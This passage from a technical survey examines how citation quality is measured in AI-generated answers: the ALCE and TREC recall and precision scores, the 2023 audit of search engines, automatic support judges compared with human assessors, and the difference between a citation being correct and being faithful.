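
The test for irrelevance can give the wrong result when sources overlap. For example, the sentence "The drug comes as a tablet and was approved in 2021" might cite a patient leaflet and a pharmacy's website, which both describe the tablet, and a regulator's notice, which gives the year of approval. The website and the notice still support the sentence if the leaflet is removed, so the test treats the leaflet as irrelevant. It treats the website as irrelevant for the same reason. Only the notice passes, and precision is 1/3, although removing both of the other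 citations would leave the claim about the tablet without a source. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, all three citations count.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalizes some partly supporting citations because its NLI model can only accept or reject a sentence. They tried prompting ChatGPT to detect partial support instead, but it performed poorly.

### The TREC weights

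TREC gives credit for partial support. In the 2024 track, full support was worth 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Thakur and colleagues define the two scores as

weighted precision = (sum of the weights) ÷ (number of citations judged),

weighted recall = (sum of the weights) ÷ (number of sentences).

Assessors judged only the first citation of each sentence, because systems could attach up to 20 passages to a sentence and the organizers preferred to spend their budget on more questions. Under this rule, a sentence with one good citation followed by 19 useless ones gets full marks, so precision can't penalize citing too much, although Thakur and colleagues describe it as doing so.

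Because each cited sentence contributes exactly one judgment, the two scores differ only through uncited sentences:

weighted recall = weighted precision × (share of sentences with a citation).

One can therefore estimate the uncited share of a system's output from its published scores. One entry built on GPT-4o had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, so roughly 36% of its sentences had no citation. The top entry in the same table scored 0.793 on both, so it cited something for every sentence.

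The 2025 track kept the weights, the first-citation rule and the score of zero for uncited sentences. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems in 2026 could attach at most three citations to a sentence and had to put the strongest first. An uncited sentence still scored 0 for recall.

### One answer under five scores

Here is an invented answer of four sentences about an asthma drug:

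1. "The drug reduced asthma attacks." This cites a trial report, which supports it.
2. "Patients take it once a day, and it costs less than an inhaler." This cites the patient leaflet, which covers only how often to take it.
3. "It comes as a tablet and was approved in 2021." This cites the leaflet for the tablet and then the regulator's notice for the approval.
4. "Its makers are now testing it in children." This has no citation.

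The table shows what each sentence contributes to each score.

| Sentence | Recall (Liu, ALCE) | Citations that count for precision (Liu, ALCE) | TREC weight | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 of 1 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | 0 | no citations | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Whole answer | 2/4 | 3/4 | recall 2/4, precision 2/3 | 4/6 |

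The fifth score is AIS, which the whole answer fails because of sentences 2 and 4.

TREC's recall equals the recall under Liu and ALCE only by coincidence. Liu and ALCE give sentence 2 no credit and sentence 3 full credit, because sentence 3's two sources jointly support it. TREC gives each sentence half a point, sentence 2 because it is partly supported and sentence 3 because the assessor judges only the leaflet and not the notice. If the writer deleted the claim about cost from sentence 2, recall would rise to 3/4 under Liu and ALCE but only to 2.5/4 under TREC.

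Judging every citation would not necessarily solve this. Irankhah and colleagues approximated the 2026 scores during development by averaging the weights of all citations in a sentence. The leaflet and the notice would each get 0.5, so sentence 3 would still score 0.5. Someone has to read the sources together to recognize that they complement each other.

Precision differs for a related reason. Liu and ALCE count four citations, three of which pass. TREC skips the notice, so it counts three citations, with weights that add up to 2.

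Counting facts gives the highest score, 4/6, because sentence 2 still gets credit for the dose and sentence 3 counts twice. Like FActScore, this method weights all facts equally, including the uncited claim about children.

Under all of these scores, the uncited sentence 4 lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. Recall also treats it like a sentence with a useless citation, even though a useless citation suggests support that isn't there, while a missing one at least shows readers that there is nothing to check. The scores would be more informative if they were reported with the share of uncited sentences.

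### Deleting citations to raise precision

Since uncited sentences do not affect precision, a system can improve its precision by removing weak citations. Suppose the asthma answer stops citing the leaflet in sentence 2. Under Liu and ALCE, precision rises from 3/4 to 3/3 and recall stays at 2/4, although the reader has lost the source for the dose. TREC's precision also rises, from 2/3 to 3/4, but its recall falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so its weights provide some protection against deleting partly useful citations.

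A sentence whose only citation gives no support scores 0 for recall, whether or not the citation is removed. Irankhah and colleagues had a language model check every citation in their system's answers and remove those that gave no support, but keep those that gave partial support. On their development questions, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 and recall stayed at 0.731. In the answers they submitted to TREC, 24.3% of the 8,003 sentences had no citation.

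Removing a useless citation is better than leaving it in, but the unsupported sentence remains. Irankhah and colleagues list this as one of their system's failures and suggest revising the sentence when its citation fails the check.

### The 2023 audit of four search engines

Liu and colleagues developed their scores for an audit they carried out in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote cited answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included past Google searches, questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Annotators rated how useful each answer seemed on a five-point scale before looking at its citations.

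| Search engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

The average recall of 51.5% became the best-known result, often reported as only half of the sentences having full support. YouChat made this average much lower because it frequently gave no citations. Without YouChat, the average would be 65%. NeevaAI's figures are not quite comparable with the others because it declined to answer 22.7% of the queries.

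Recall varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% for Google searches that had a short answer in Wikipedia but 44.3% for the All Souls questions, such as "What are the functions of fashion?" Liu and colleagues suspect that the engines made unsupported claims when they found no page that addressed the question directly. These systems are long out of date, and later audits have tested their successors.

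The audit also reported a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness. Liu and colleagues conclude that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the correlation uses only four data points, the averages for each engine in the table, and the average usefulness ratings span less than 0.3 points. It does not establish that, within any one engine, the answers rated more useful had worse citations.

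Across the same study's 12 sets of queries, however, average citation precision and usefulness are positively correlated, at about 0.74. Questions with a simple answer tended to get responses that were both useful and well cited, while responses to essay questions scored low on both. The safer reading of the −0.96 is that Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, and YouChat the reverse.

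### Copying earns nearly perfect scores

Liu and colleagues attribute Bing Chat's result to copying. Its sentences were much closer to their supporting passages than the other engines' sentences were, by a standard measure of shared word sequences. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer was off topic.

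A copied sentence passes any test of support, because every text entails itself. Gao and colleagues tested how well a system could score by copying. For questions with several correct answers, such as when the US broke away from England, they replaced the model's answer with text copied from the first search result. The table compares two such shortcuts with answers that ChatGPT wrote from five passages.

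| Answer | Fluency | Expected answers included (%) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| The whole passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| The passage's first two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

The fluency score compares the text with human-written answers, and the whole passage scores badly partly because it is much longer than they are. The two-sentence extract looks as natural as ChatGPT's answer and has far better citations, but it contains fewer than half as many of the expected answers. ALCE therefore reports citation scores only alongside fluency and correctness, since a high citation score alone may just mean that a system summarizes very little.

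### Scoring each claim separately

Liu and ALCE both apply their formulas to whole sentences, even when a writer has placed citations next to specific claims within a sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024) contrasts two versions of the sentence "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", one with all its citation markers at the end and one with a marker after "glass" and the rest after "plastic". The second version shows the reader which sources to check for each claim, but a sentence-level score does not distinguish between the two.

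The paper mainly objects that sentence-level scoring can reject a good citation. Suppose a sentence makes two claims. The source cited after the first claim supports both, while the source cited after the second supports only the second. ALCE scores the first source as sufficient for the whole sentence and marks the second as irrelevant, even though it supports the claim it follows. Joining all the passages cited in a sentence can also exceed the NLI model's input limit, in which case the model may miss the evidence.

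*ALiiCE* instead uses the grammar of the sentence to match each group of citation markers to its claim. It then calculates recall and precision for each claim, using only the sources attached to that claim. This gives lower recall and higher precision than ALCE. For GPT-4's answers with mid-sentence citations, recall fell from 76.0% under ALCE to 69.3%, while precision rose from 66.1% to 75.7%. Recall probably fell because a source placed after the wrong claim no longer counts as support for the right one.

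The grammatical analysis sometimes garbles the claims it extracts. From a sentence about X-ray signs of fetal death, it extracted the claim that these signs "include gas Deuel's halo sign", which runs two separate signs together. Such errors seem to matter little, since fewer than 1% of the verdicts changed when GPT-3.5 cleaned up the extracted claims.

The method can divide a sentence only if it has at least two groups of markers, so it applies to fewer cases than its name for the task, "fine-grained" citation, might suggest. In the asthma answer, it could match the leaflet to the claim about the tablet and the notice to the claim about approval if each marker came after its own claim. It could not divide sentence 2, which has only one marker. Even if that marker came directly after "once a day", the method would check the leaflet against the whole sentence, including the cost. Few answers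 in the study had citations in mid-sentence, and in one test of GPT-3.5 only 8% did. The published definition also scores only claims with markers attached, and does not specify how to count a sentence that has none.

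## Judging support with people and with models

Every citation score depends on judging whether a source supports a sentence. Human judgments are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from the 2023 audit of search engines that work out to about a dollar per judgment. Researchers therefore use automatic judges for much of this work and compare a sample of the verdicts with human ones.

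We can try the main kinds of automatic judge on the sentence "The drug reduced attacks and hospital stays." It cites the invented asthma trial from earlier: "In a randomised trial of 120 adults with mild asthma, the drug reduced attacks over eight weeks." The source supports the claim about attacks but not the one about hospital stays.

### Word overlap

ROUGE scores measure how many words or word sequences two texts share. Researchers usually use them to compare a system's summary with one written by a person, but they can also compare it with the source. Four of the seven words in the asthma sentence appear in the source ("the", "drug", "reduced" and "attacks"), so its word overlap is 4/7, or 57%.

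The unsupported words lower the score, but so would any other words that aren't in the source. "Patients had fewer flare-ups on the medicine" is faithful but scores 14% because it shares only "the" with the source. "The drug reduced asthma attacks in 120 adults over eight months" gets the duration wrong but scores 91%.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives a real example. An article reported the death of the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898. One system's summary said that she "has died on March 5, 1898". Every word comes from the article, but the date is her birth date.

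In one study, ROUGE, which measures word overlap, had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's judgments of faithfulness for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. There was no significant correlation for the XSum summaries, which are more abstractive and most need checking.

### Questions about the summary

FEQA, the method that Durmus and colleagues proposed, compares answers instead of wording:

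1. A parser picks out the names and noun phrases in a summary sentence. Each one becomes an expected answer.
2. A language model writes a question for each expected answer.
3. Another model answers the questions from the source alone.
4. The program compares the two sets of answers word by word and averages the results.

For the asthma sentence, one question might be "What did the drug reduce?" The expected answer is "attacks and hospital stays", but the source yields only "attacks". This matches one of the four expected words, so its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) is 0.4. Another question might be "What reduced attacks and hospital stays?" The source yields "the drug", which scores 1, so the average is 0.7. The second question presupposes the unsupported claim about hospital stays, and a model that answers it anyway inflates the sentence's score.

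FEQA's correlation with human judgments was 0.32 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.26 for XSum. This was higher than any other method in the study, but still weak. When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, about 94% were well formed, but the answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. The word-by-word comparison also penalizes correct answers, giving "Donald Trump" only partial credit if the expected answer is "the President of the United States Donald Trump".

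### NLI models and long sources

An NLI model estimates how likely it is that the source (the premise) entails the summary sentence (the hypothesis). A threshold turns the estimate into a yes or no. A good model rejects the asthma sentence because the trial report does not entail anything about hospital stays, but it would give the same answer for a sentence with no support at all.

Early NLI models relied heavily on shared words. The one Durmus and colleagues tested gave a 73% score to a claim that inspectors had rated a hospital ward in Wrexham "inadequate". In the source sentence, inspectors said only that staff were under considerable pressure while ambulances waited outside.

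Long sources cause a separate problem, because many of these models accept only 512 tokens, a few hundred words. A program therefore has to split the source. A method called SummaC scores every source sentence against every summary sentence and combines the results. Other methods use longer chunks and accept a claim if any chunk supports it. If *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*) is the model's score for claim *c* and chunk *D*ⱼ, the final score is

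max over *j* of *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*).

This rule fails when the evidence is spread across chunks. If one chunk of a longer trial report covered attacks and another covered hospital stays, the whole report would support the asthma sentence, but neither chunk alone would.

Splitting a source into chunks can also separate a phrase from what it refers to. In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) describe a claim that some people want to allow performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The cited chunk contained an argument that child athletes should be allowed "the same drugs", without naming them. Human annotators marked the claim as fully supported, but the NLI model gave it a score of 0.055 out of 1.

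### Small trained checkers

Ordinary NLI training data contains few claims that combine several facts from different parts of a document. *MiniCheck* uses GPT-4 to create such examples. For the claim "The drug reduced attacks in adults", GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only in combination, such as "Attacks fell among participants who took the drug" and "All participants were over 18". It then writes one document containing both facts and another that omits one of them. The documents are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so the checker has to learn to detect the missing fact.

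A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes one sentence at a time. The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset. The best version of the model has 770 million parameters and in 2024 matched GPT-4's accuracy across ten datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost.

MiniCheck gives one verdict per sentence, and a single unsupported fact should make the whole sentence fail. In one example, a summary states that experts reject airlines' claim that weather and labour problems are beyond the airlines' control. In the interview, the expert accepted the claim about weather and rejected only the one about labour. The sentence fails even though three of its four facts have support. The asthma sentence should fail too, and again the verdict would not show that half of the sentence is correct.

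### Language models as judges

An LLM can judge support without special training. A developer writes a prompt containing the label definitions, the sentence and the cited passage, and the model returns a label. Thakur and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in the TREC 2024 study. Their prompt included the "according to the citation" test as a suggestion, and they had the model label support as full, partial or none, without an explanation. The correct label for the asthma sentence is partial support. With a different prompt, a developer could also have the model identify the words that lack support.

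The wording of the prompt affects how strict the judge is. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every factual detail in a claim, it wrongly accepted fewer claims but wrongly rejected more, so its overall accuracy barely improved.

Developers also have to choose which text the judge should split into claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested two options on correct but incomplete answers, labelled "partially supported". When the judges split the answer into claims, they recognized between 12.5% (Gemini Flash Lite) and 55.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) of these answers. When they split the reference text instead and looked for each of its claims in the answer, they recognized 74.5% to 95%.

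The advice is reversed for claims that go beyond their source, because a judge has to split the summary sentence to find them. The asthma trial's report never mentions hospital stays, so a judge that splits only the report into claims has no reason to look for them.

### ALCE's judge compared with people

ALCE, the benchmark for cited answers, uses an NLI model to calculate citation recall and precision. Gao and colleagues hired people to check answers from three systems. The model's verdicts matched theirs in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision.

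In judging citation recall, the model found 82.3% of the sentences with insufficient citations, and 84.2% of the sentences it flagged did have insufficient citations. In judging citation precision, it found 75.6% of the irrelevant citations, but only 66.1% of the citations it flagged were irrelevant. Gao and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the model's inability to detect partial support.

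Averages were more accurate than single verdicts. On one dataset, citation recall for ChatGPT's answers was 74.7% when judged by people and 75.3% when judged by ALCE. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out over many sentences, so a judge can score a whole system accurately and still be unreliable on individual sentences.

### Metrics under three levels of support

Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues tested a range of metrics on the pairs of statements and citations from the 2023 audit of search engines. Because most metrics give a score instead of a label, the researchers took two levels of support at a time and measured how well the score separated them. In the table, 100% means the metric always scored the better supported pair higher, and 50% is equivalent to guessing.

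| Metric | Full or none (%) | Full or partial (%) | Partial or none (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS, the NLI model that ALCE uses | 92.6 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| AlignScore, a smaller entailment model | 90.8 | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| SummaC, trained version | 85.0 | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| BERTScore, which compares words by meaning | 91.6 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5, asked for one of three labels | 57.8 | 52.8 | 55.5 |

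Every metric except GPT-3.5 separated full support from no support fairly well, but all of them did worse at separating partial support from either one. AutoAIS was best at telling full from partial support, while BERTScore was better than AutoAIS at telling partial from none. This fits how the two work, since AutoAIS uses an entailment model, which gives a low score if any part of the claim is missing from the source, and BERTScore measures similarity, so its score rises with whatever the two texts have in common.

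One statement contrasted love, which leads to growth, with being in love, which is about ownership. Its source supported only the part about growth. AutoAIS gave the statement a score of 0.0004, almost the same as the score for no support.

The cited pages were too long for most of the metrics, so the researchers split them into chunks of up to 150 words and labeled each chunk using the evidence the annotators had marked. A chunk could therefore count as full support even if some of the evidence was in another chunk, which may explain some of the metrics' apparent errors. GPT-3.5 performed near chance here but clearly better in *AttributionBench*, so the prompt used here may partly explain its poor results.

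### AttributionBench and its errors

Li and colleagues combined seven datasets into a benchmark and reduced their labels to "attributable" and "not attributable", with equal numbers of each. They scored models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. After training on the benchmark, GPT-3.5 averaged 77.7% on test questions from the datasets it had trained on and 81.9% on other datasets. GPT-4, which had no such training but reasoned before answering, scored 73.3% and 78.9%. On questions written by experts in their own fields, no model exceeded 62%.

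The researchers examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made without extra training. In 66% of them, it missed a detail or drew the wrong inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man had become a traitor to his party, although the source suggested only that he had fallen out of favour with the regime.

Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had read whole web pages, while the model received only the passages they had copied out. In some of these cases the passage lacked enough information to settle the label, and in others the label was wrong or could not be derived from the passage.

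One published example shows how hard it is to decide who made the mistake. Annotators had accepted the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002, GPT-3.5 rejected it, and Li and colleagues concluded that the passage could not support the annotators' label. But according to the passage, by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier", which would be 2002, so the annotators seem to have been right.

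### The TREC comparison

The largest comparison of human and model judgments covers 45 submissions to the TREC 2024 track for cited answers, on 36 topics. The topics came from Bing searches that call for long answers. Human assessors made 10,907 judgments of support, each for a sentence and the first passage it cited. GPT-4o judged the same pairs.

The assessors judged pairs from scratch for 22 topics. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. The assessors and GPT-4o agreed on 56% of the 6,742 pairs judged from scratch and on 72% of the 4,165 pairs where the assessors started from GPT-4o's label. The published totals imply a low kappa, about 0.33, for the pairs judged from scratch.

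The table shows how the labels combined, as percentages of all pairs in each condition. The number before the slash is for labels made from scratch, and the number after it is for edited labels. Some cells are calculated from the published totals.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 / 37.5 | 8.9 / 4.8 | 1.5 / 1.2 |
| Partial | 9.8 / 5.3 | 11.9 / 18.7 | 2.8 / 1.8 |
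| None | 5.9 / 6.3 | 15.1 / 8.5 | 13.7 / 15.9 |

When assessors worked from scratch, 83% of their disagreements with GPT-4o involved a "partial" label, compared with about 65% if the labels had been unrelated. In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o called a pair partly supported and the assessor called it unsupported. Only a third of GPT-4o's "partial" labels matched the assessor's.

GPT-4o was also more lenient overall, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, while the assessors found none in 35%. Thakur and colleagues report that the model sometimes chose "partial" when a passage was merely on the same theme, and sometimes missed unsupported information at the end of a sentence.

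GPT-4o and the assessors agreed much more on the ranking of the submissions than on individual labels. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, was above 0.79, meaning that they put roughly nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order. A judge that is too lenient with every system can still rank them correctly, but its scores will be too high.

### Human labels as the standard

A 56% match with the assessors means 56% accuracy only if the assessors were always right. To test this, Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors per topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch. For pairs from the edited condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 52% (kappa 0.27) and with the original assessor on 37% (kappa 0.07). For pairs that the assessors had judged from scratch, the kappas were 0.29 and −0.03.

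The sample contains only pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had already disagreed, so the new judge could match at most one of them each time. This keeps both kappas low, and they therefore do not measure how well people usually agree.

The results give a rough upper limit on agreement between the new judge and the assessor. In the from-scratch condition, the two matched on 31% of the disputed pairs. Even if they had agreed on every undisputed pair, they would have agreed on only about 70% of all pairs (56% plus 31% of the remaining 44%). By this estimate, a perfect judge could have differed from the assessors on many pairs.

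Some of the assessors' errors were oversights. One assessor found no support for a sentence that gave the ages of Swift and Joe Jonas as 19, although the passage gave both ages. Another judged a sentence about Harry Styles fully supported, but the published excerpt of the cited passage does not mention him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew.

The corrections are also open to dispute. One sentence stated that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the passage reported this about only one, John Mayer. The researchers list "full support" as the correct label and GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake. But evidence about one partner doesn't establish a claim about several, so GPT-4o's label is at least as defensible.

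In the disputed pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial" about half the time, the assessors chose "none" 47% of the time, and the new judge chose "full" 50% of the time, so the new judge did not simply side with GPT-4o. One additional judge, who was also lenient, cannot establish which labels were correct. The study provides stronger evidence that people disagree about what counts as partial support than that GPT-4o is more accurate than they are.

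Annotators find it harder to agree on whether abstractive text is faithful. Durmus and colleagues measured the share of annotators who held the majority view on whether a summary sentence was faithful. The average was 95% for a BERT-based system's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 70% for the same system's XSum summaries. With only two options, this share cannot fall below 50%.

### Whether the model's label influenced people

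Agreement in the TREC study rose by 16 points when the assessors could see GPT-4o's label. They may have deferred to the model, or the label may have helped them notice evidence they would otherwise have missed. The topics also differed between the two conditions, and some may have been easier.

The changes suggest that assessors deferred somewhat to GPT-4o. Disagreements between neighbouring labels, such as partial and full, fell from 37% of pairs when assessors worked from scratch to 20% when they edited the model's labels. But the share of pairs where GPT-4o found full support and assessors found none barely changed, at 5.9% from scratch and 6.3% with editing. Assessors seem to have corrected what they saw as clear errors and accepted the model's label in borderline cases, which often involve partial support.

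If the label had mainly helped assessors find evidence, their remaining disagreements with GPT-4o should have been better founded. The new judge agreed with them on 37% of disputed pairs in this condition, compared with 31% without the label. That difference is too small to settle the question, especially since the topics also differed. A clearer test would give people the same pairs with and without labels, some of them deliberately wrong. Until then, agreement between a model and people who have seen its answer is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

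### How accurate newer judges are

Newer judges agree with people more often than GPT-4o, which is now outdated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, the judge in their 2026 study of medical claims and quotes. Two people labelled 70 claim-quote pairs, of which the model had labelled 30 fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither. One person agreed with the model on 91.4% of the pairs and the other on 88.6%, and the two agreed with each other on 91.4%.

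Both people confirmed all 30 of the model's "full" verdicts. Of its 30 "partial" verdicts, one person confirmed 26 (87%) and the other 25 (83%). In every disagreement, the person found more support than the model, whereas GPT-4o had usually been more lenient than the TREC assessors.

About 85% is much higher than the third of GPT-4o's "partial" verdicts that assessors confirmed, but the model is only one possible reason. Judges have less to overlook in a short quote than in a TREC passage of 500 to 1,000 characters, and the TREC assessors also made errors. With only 30 verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere from about two thirds to 95%. Judges will probably do worse on long web pages, where they first have to find the evidence.

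On the simpler question of whether a claim is supported or not, current model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three models with two annotators. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2% of 102 claims and with the other on 95.0% of 101. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.2 being stricter about overstatement, so whether those rejections were errors depends on how much overstatement one accepts.

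When judges agree this closely with people, it is hard to tell which judge is best from a few hundred human labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations and found no statistically clear difference in how well they assessed factual support. But the reference labels came from a council of six language models, so an error shared by all six would have counted as correct.

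Different models may make the same errors, so agreement between them can't replace checking them against people. Thakur and colleagues also gave their 537 disputed pairs to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company than GPT-4o. Llama agreed with GPT-4o fairly well (kappas of 0.60 and 0.46 in the two conditions) but agreed with the assessors less often than chance would predict.

### Judges that helped to produce the answer

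A model might judge its own writing too leniently, since it could repeat the faulty inference it made when writing. In 2023, Yue and colleagues reported that GPT-4 judged answers from Bing's chatbot with about 85% accuracy, but they warned that the result might have been distorted because the chatbot also ran on GPT-4.

Later evidence is only indirect. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) examined whether an LLM judge reads machine-written sentences differently from human ones. The judge's agreement with the majority of three people was similar for sentences by GPT-5.1 (kappa 0.51) and by human authors (0.60). However, the judges were Gemini and DeepSeek models, which had not written the sentences. They labelled the purpose of each citation, such as support or contrast, not whether the source backed the claim.

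A direct test for self-preference would have several models write cited answers, have each model judge all of them, and compare the verdicts with people's. A biased judge would wrongly accept more unsupported claims in its own answers than in the others'. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but Llama and GPT-4o may share errors, which suggests that the protection is limited.

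A judge's errors can also inflate a score even when the judge doesn't favour its own writing. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and used ALCE's NLI model to choose the one with the highest citation recall. On one dataset, this raised recall by 8.6 points when ALCE measured it (from 75.3% to 83.9%), but by only 4.6 points when people did (from 74.7% to 79.3%). Choosing the highest-scoring answer also favours answers whose faults the judge missed, so a system tuned with one judge needs testing with another, preferably a person.

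## How citations are attached, and whether the source shaped the claim

A person or model judging support sees only the finished sentence and its source, not how the system produced them. One system may restate a page it has just retrieved, while another writes the same sentence from what it learned in training and then finds the same page to support it. This difference affects which unsupported claims end up in an answer and whether a citation reveals anything about where the claim came from.

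### Three ways to attach a citation

Suppose someone asks what the invented asthma drug does, and the only relevant page is the report of the eight-week trial.

A system can write first and look for sources afterwards. The model might write from memory that the drug reduced attacks and hospital stays. A search then returns the trial report as the closest match, and the system cites it even though it supports only half of the sentence. The model wrote the unsupported half before the search began, and a search for the closest page returns something even if no page supports the whole sentence.

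*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods: having ChatGPT write an answer and then searching for passages to cite, and giving it the passages in advance and telling it to cite them. On ALCE's questions with several correct answers, the combined score for citation recall and precision was 27.1% when ChatGPT wrote first and 71.2% when it had the passages. On requests for simple explanations, the scores were 14.6% and 48.2%. However, the explanations that ChatGPT wrote first contained more of the expected points (18.8%, compared with 12.5%). ChatGPT produced useful material from memory, but the search often failed to match it with a supporting passage.

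A system can also write the text and the citations together. The model receives numbered passages and inserts their numbers as it writes. The passages help, but the model writes from left to right, so by the time it reaches the citation marker, it has already written "and hospital stays" and cannot go back and delete it. It can then cite the report, which supports half of the sentence, or cite nothing.

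The strictest procedure is to choose the evidence first and write only from that. Huang, Feng and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-2-7B, to copy out supporting quotes before answering. Some answers still did not match their quotes, so they trained the model further to prefer answers that did. Their method improved citation quality by an average of 14.2% over the methods they compared it with, but it required generating and filtering about 8,000 training answers.

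A stricter version gives the writing model only the evidence. In *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), a program extracted the most important sentences from news articles, reports on cyber attacks and posts about disasters. GPT-3.5 was then told to paraphrase the extract without adding anything. Analysts found full support for 58.9% of GPT-3.5's sentences about disasters and at least 74% in each of the other two groups. All three rates were higher than when GPT-3.5 summarized the documents directly.

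The comparison favours the paraphrases, though. For each summary sentence, the analysts saw three source sentences that a program had selected. The program chose from an extract of about five sentences for the news paraphrases, so it was unlikely to miss the evidence, but it had to search the full documents for the ordinary summaries. Choosing evidence first also does little to prevent dropped conditions, because the paraphrase cannot restore a phrase such as "over eight weeks" if the extract omits it.

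### Citing during or after writing

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared four methods that cite during writing with four that cite afterwards, nearly all using Llama 3.1 8B. Each dataset came with a list of reference citations. In the table, "agreement" combines precision and recall against that list. The paper calls this citation correctness, but the measure does not directly test whether a source supports a claim. "Coverage" is the share of reference citations that appear in the answer. All figures are percentages.

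| Dataset | Agreement, during | Agreement, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions) | 21 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12 | 12 | 65 | 78 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27 | 26 | 97 | 99 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 94 | 75 | 27 | 74 |

Two people also checked 100 outputs per method and dataset. The cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the outputs with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes settings and during writing where precision matters most.

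The coverage figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall almost identically, but they must have measured different things, because an agreement score of 94% is impossible with a recall of 27%. The methods differed in more than timing. The advanced method for citing afterwards verifies each citation before keeping it, which may explain why it did so much better than ChatGPT's single search in the earlier comparison. In some tests, retrieval mattered more than timing. On FEVER, it raised agreement for citing during writing from 27% to 77%.

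In the FEVER test, the methods that cite afterwards also received a finished statement and only had to find a source for it. This measures how well a system can find sources for existing text, not how many unsupported claims it would write.

### Citation correctness and citation faithfulness

A cited source may fully support a sentence even if the model didn't use it to write that sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) introduced the term citation faithfulness for this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They published an expanded version in 2025 as *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*.

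Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation, which could have come about in three ways:

- The model took the answer from document 1 and cites it. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model had the answer from training, looked for a document that agreed and cites document 1. The citation is correct but not faithful.
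- The model had the answer from training and cites document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin". The citation is neither correct nor faithful.

The first two cases look identical to the reader. In the other two, the model generates an answer from memory and then finds a document to cite for it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

Formally, let *A* be the set of retrieved documents and *s* a statement that expresses the claim *c*. Citing document *a* for *s* is faithful if it meets three conditions:

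1. *a* is in *A*.
2. *a* supports *c*. This is citation correctness.
3. *a* had a causal effect on *c*.

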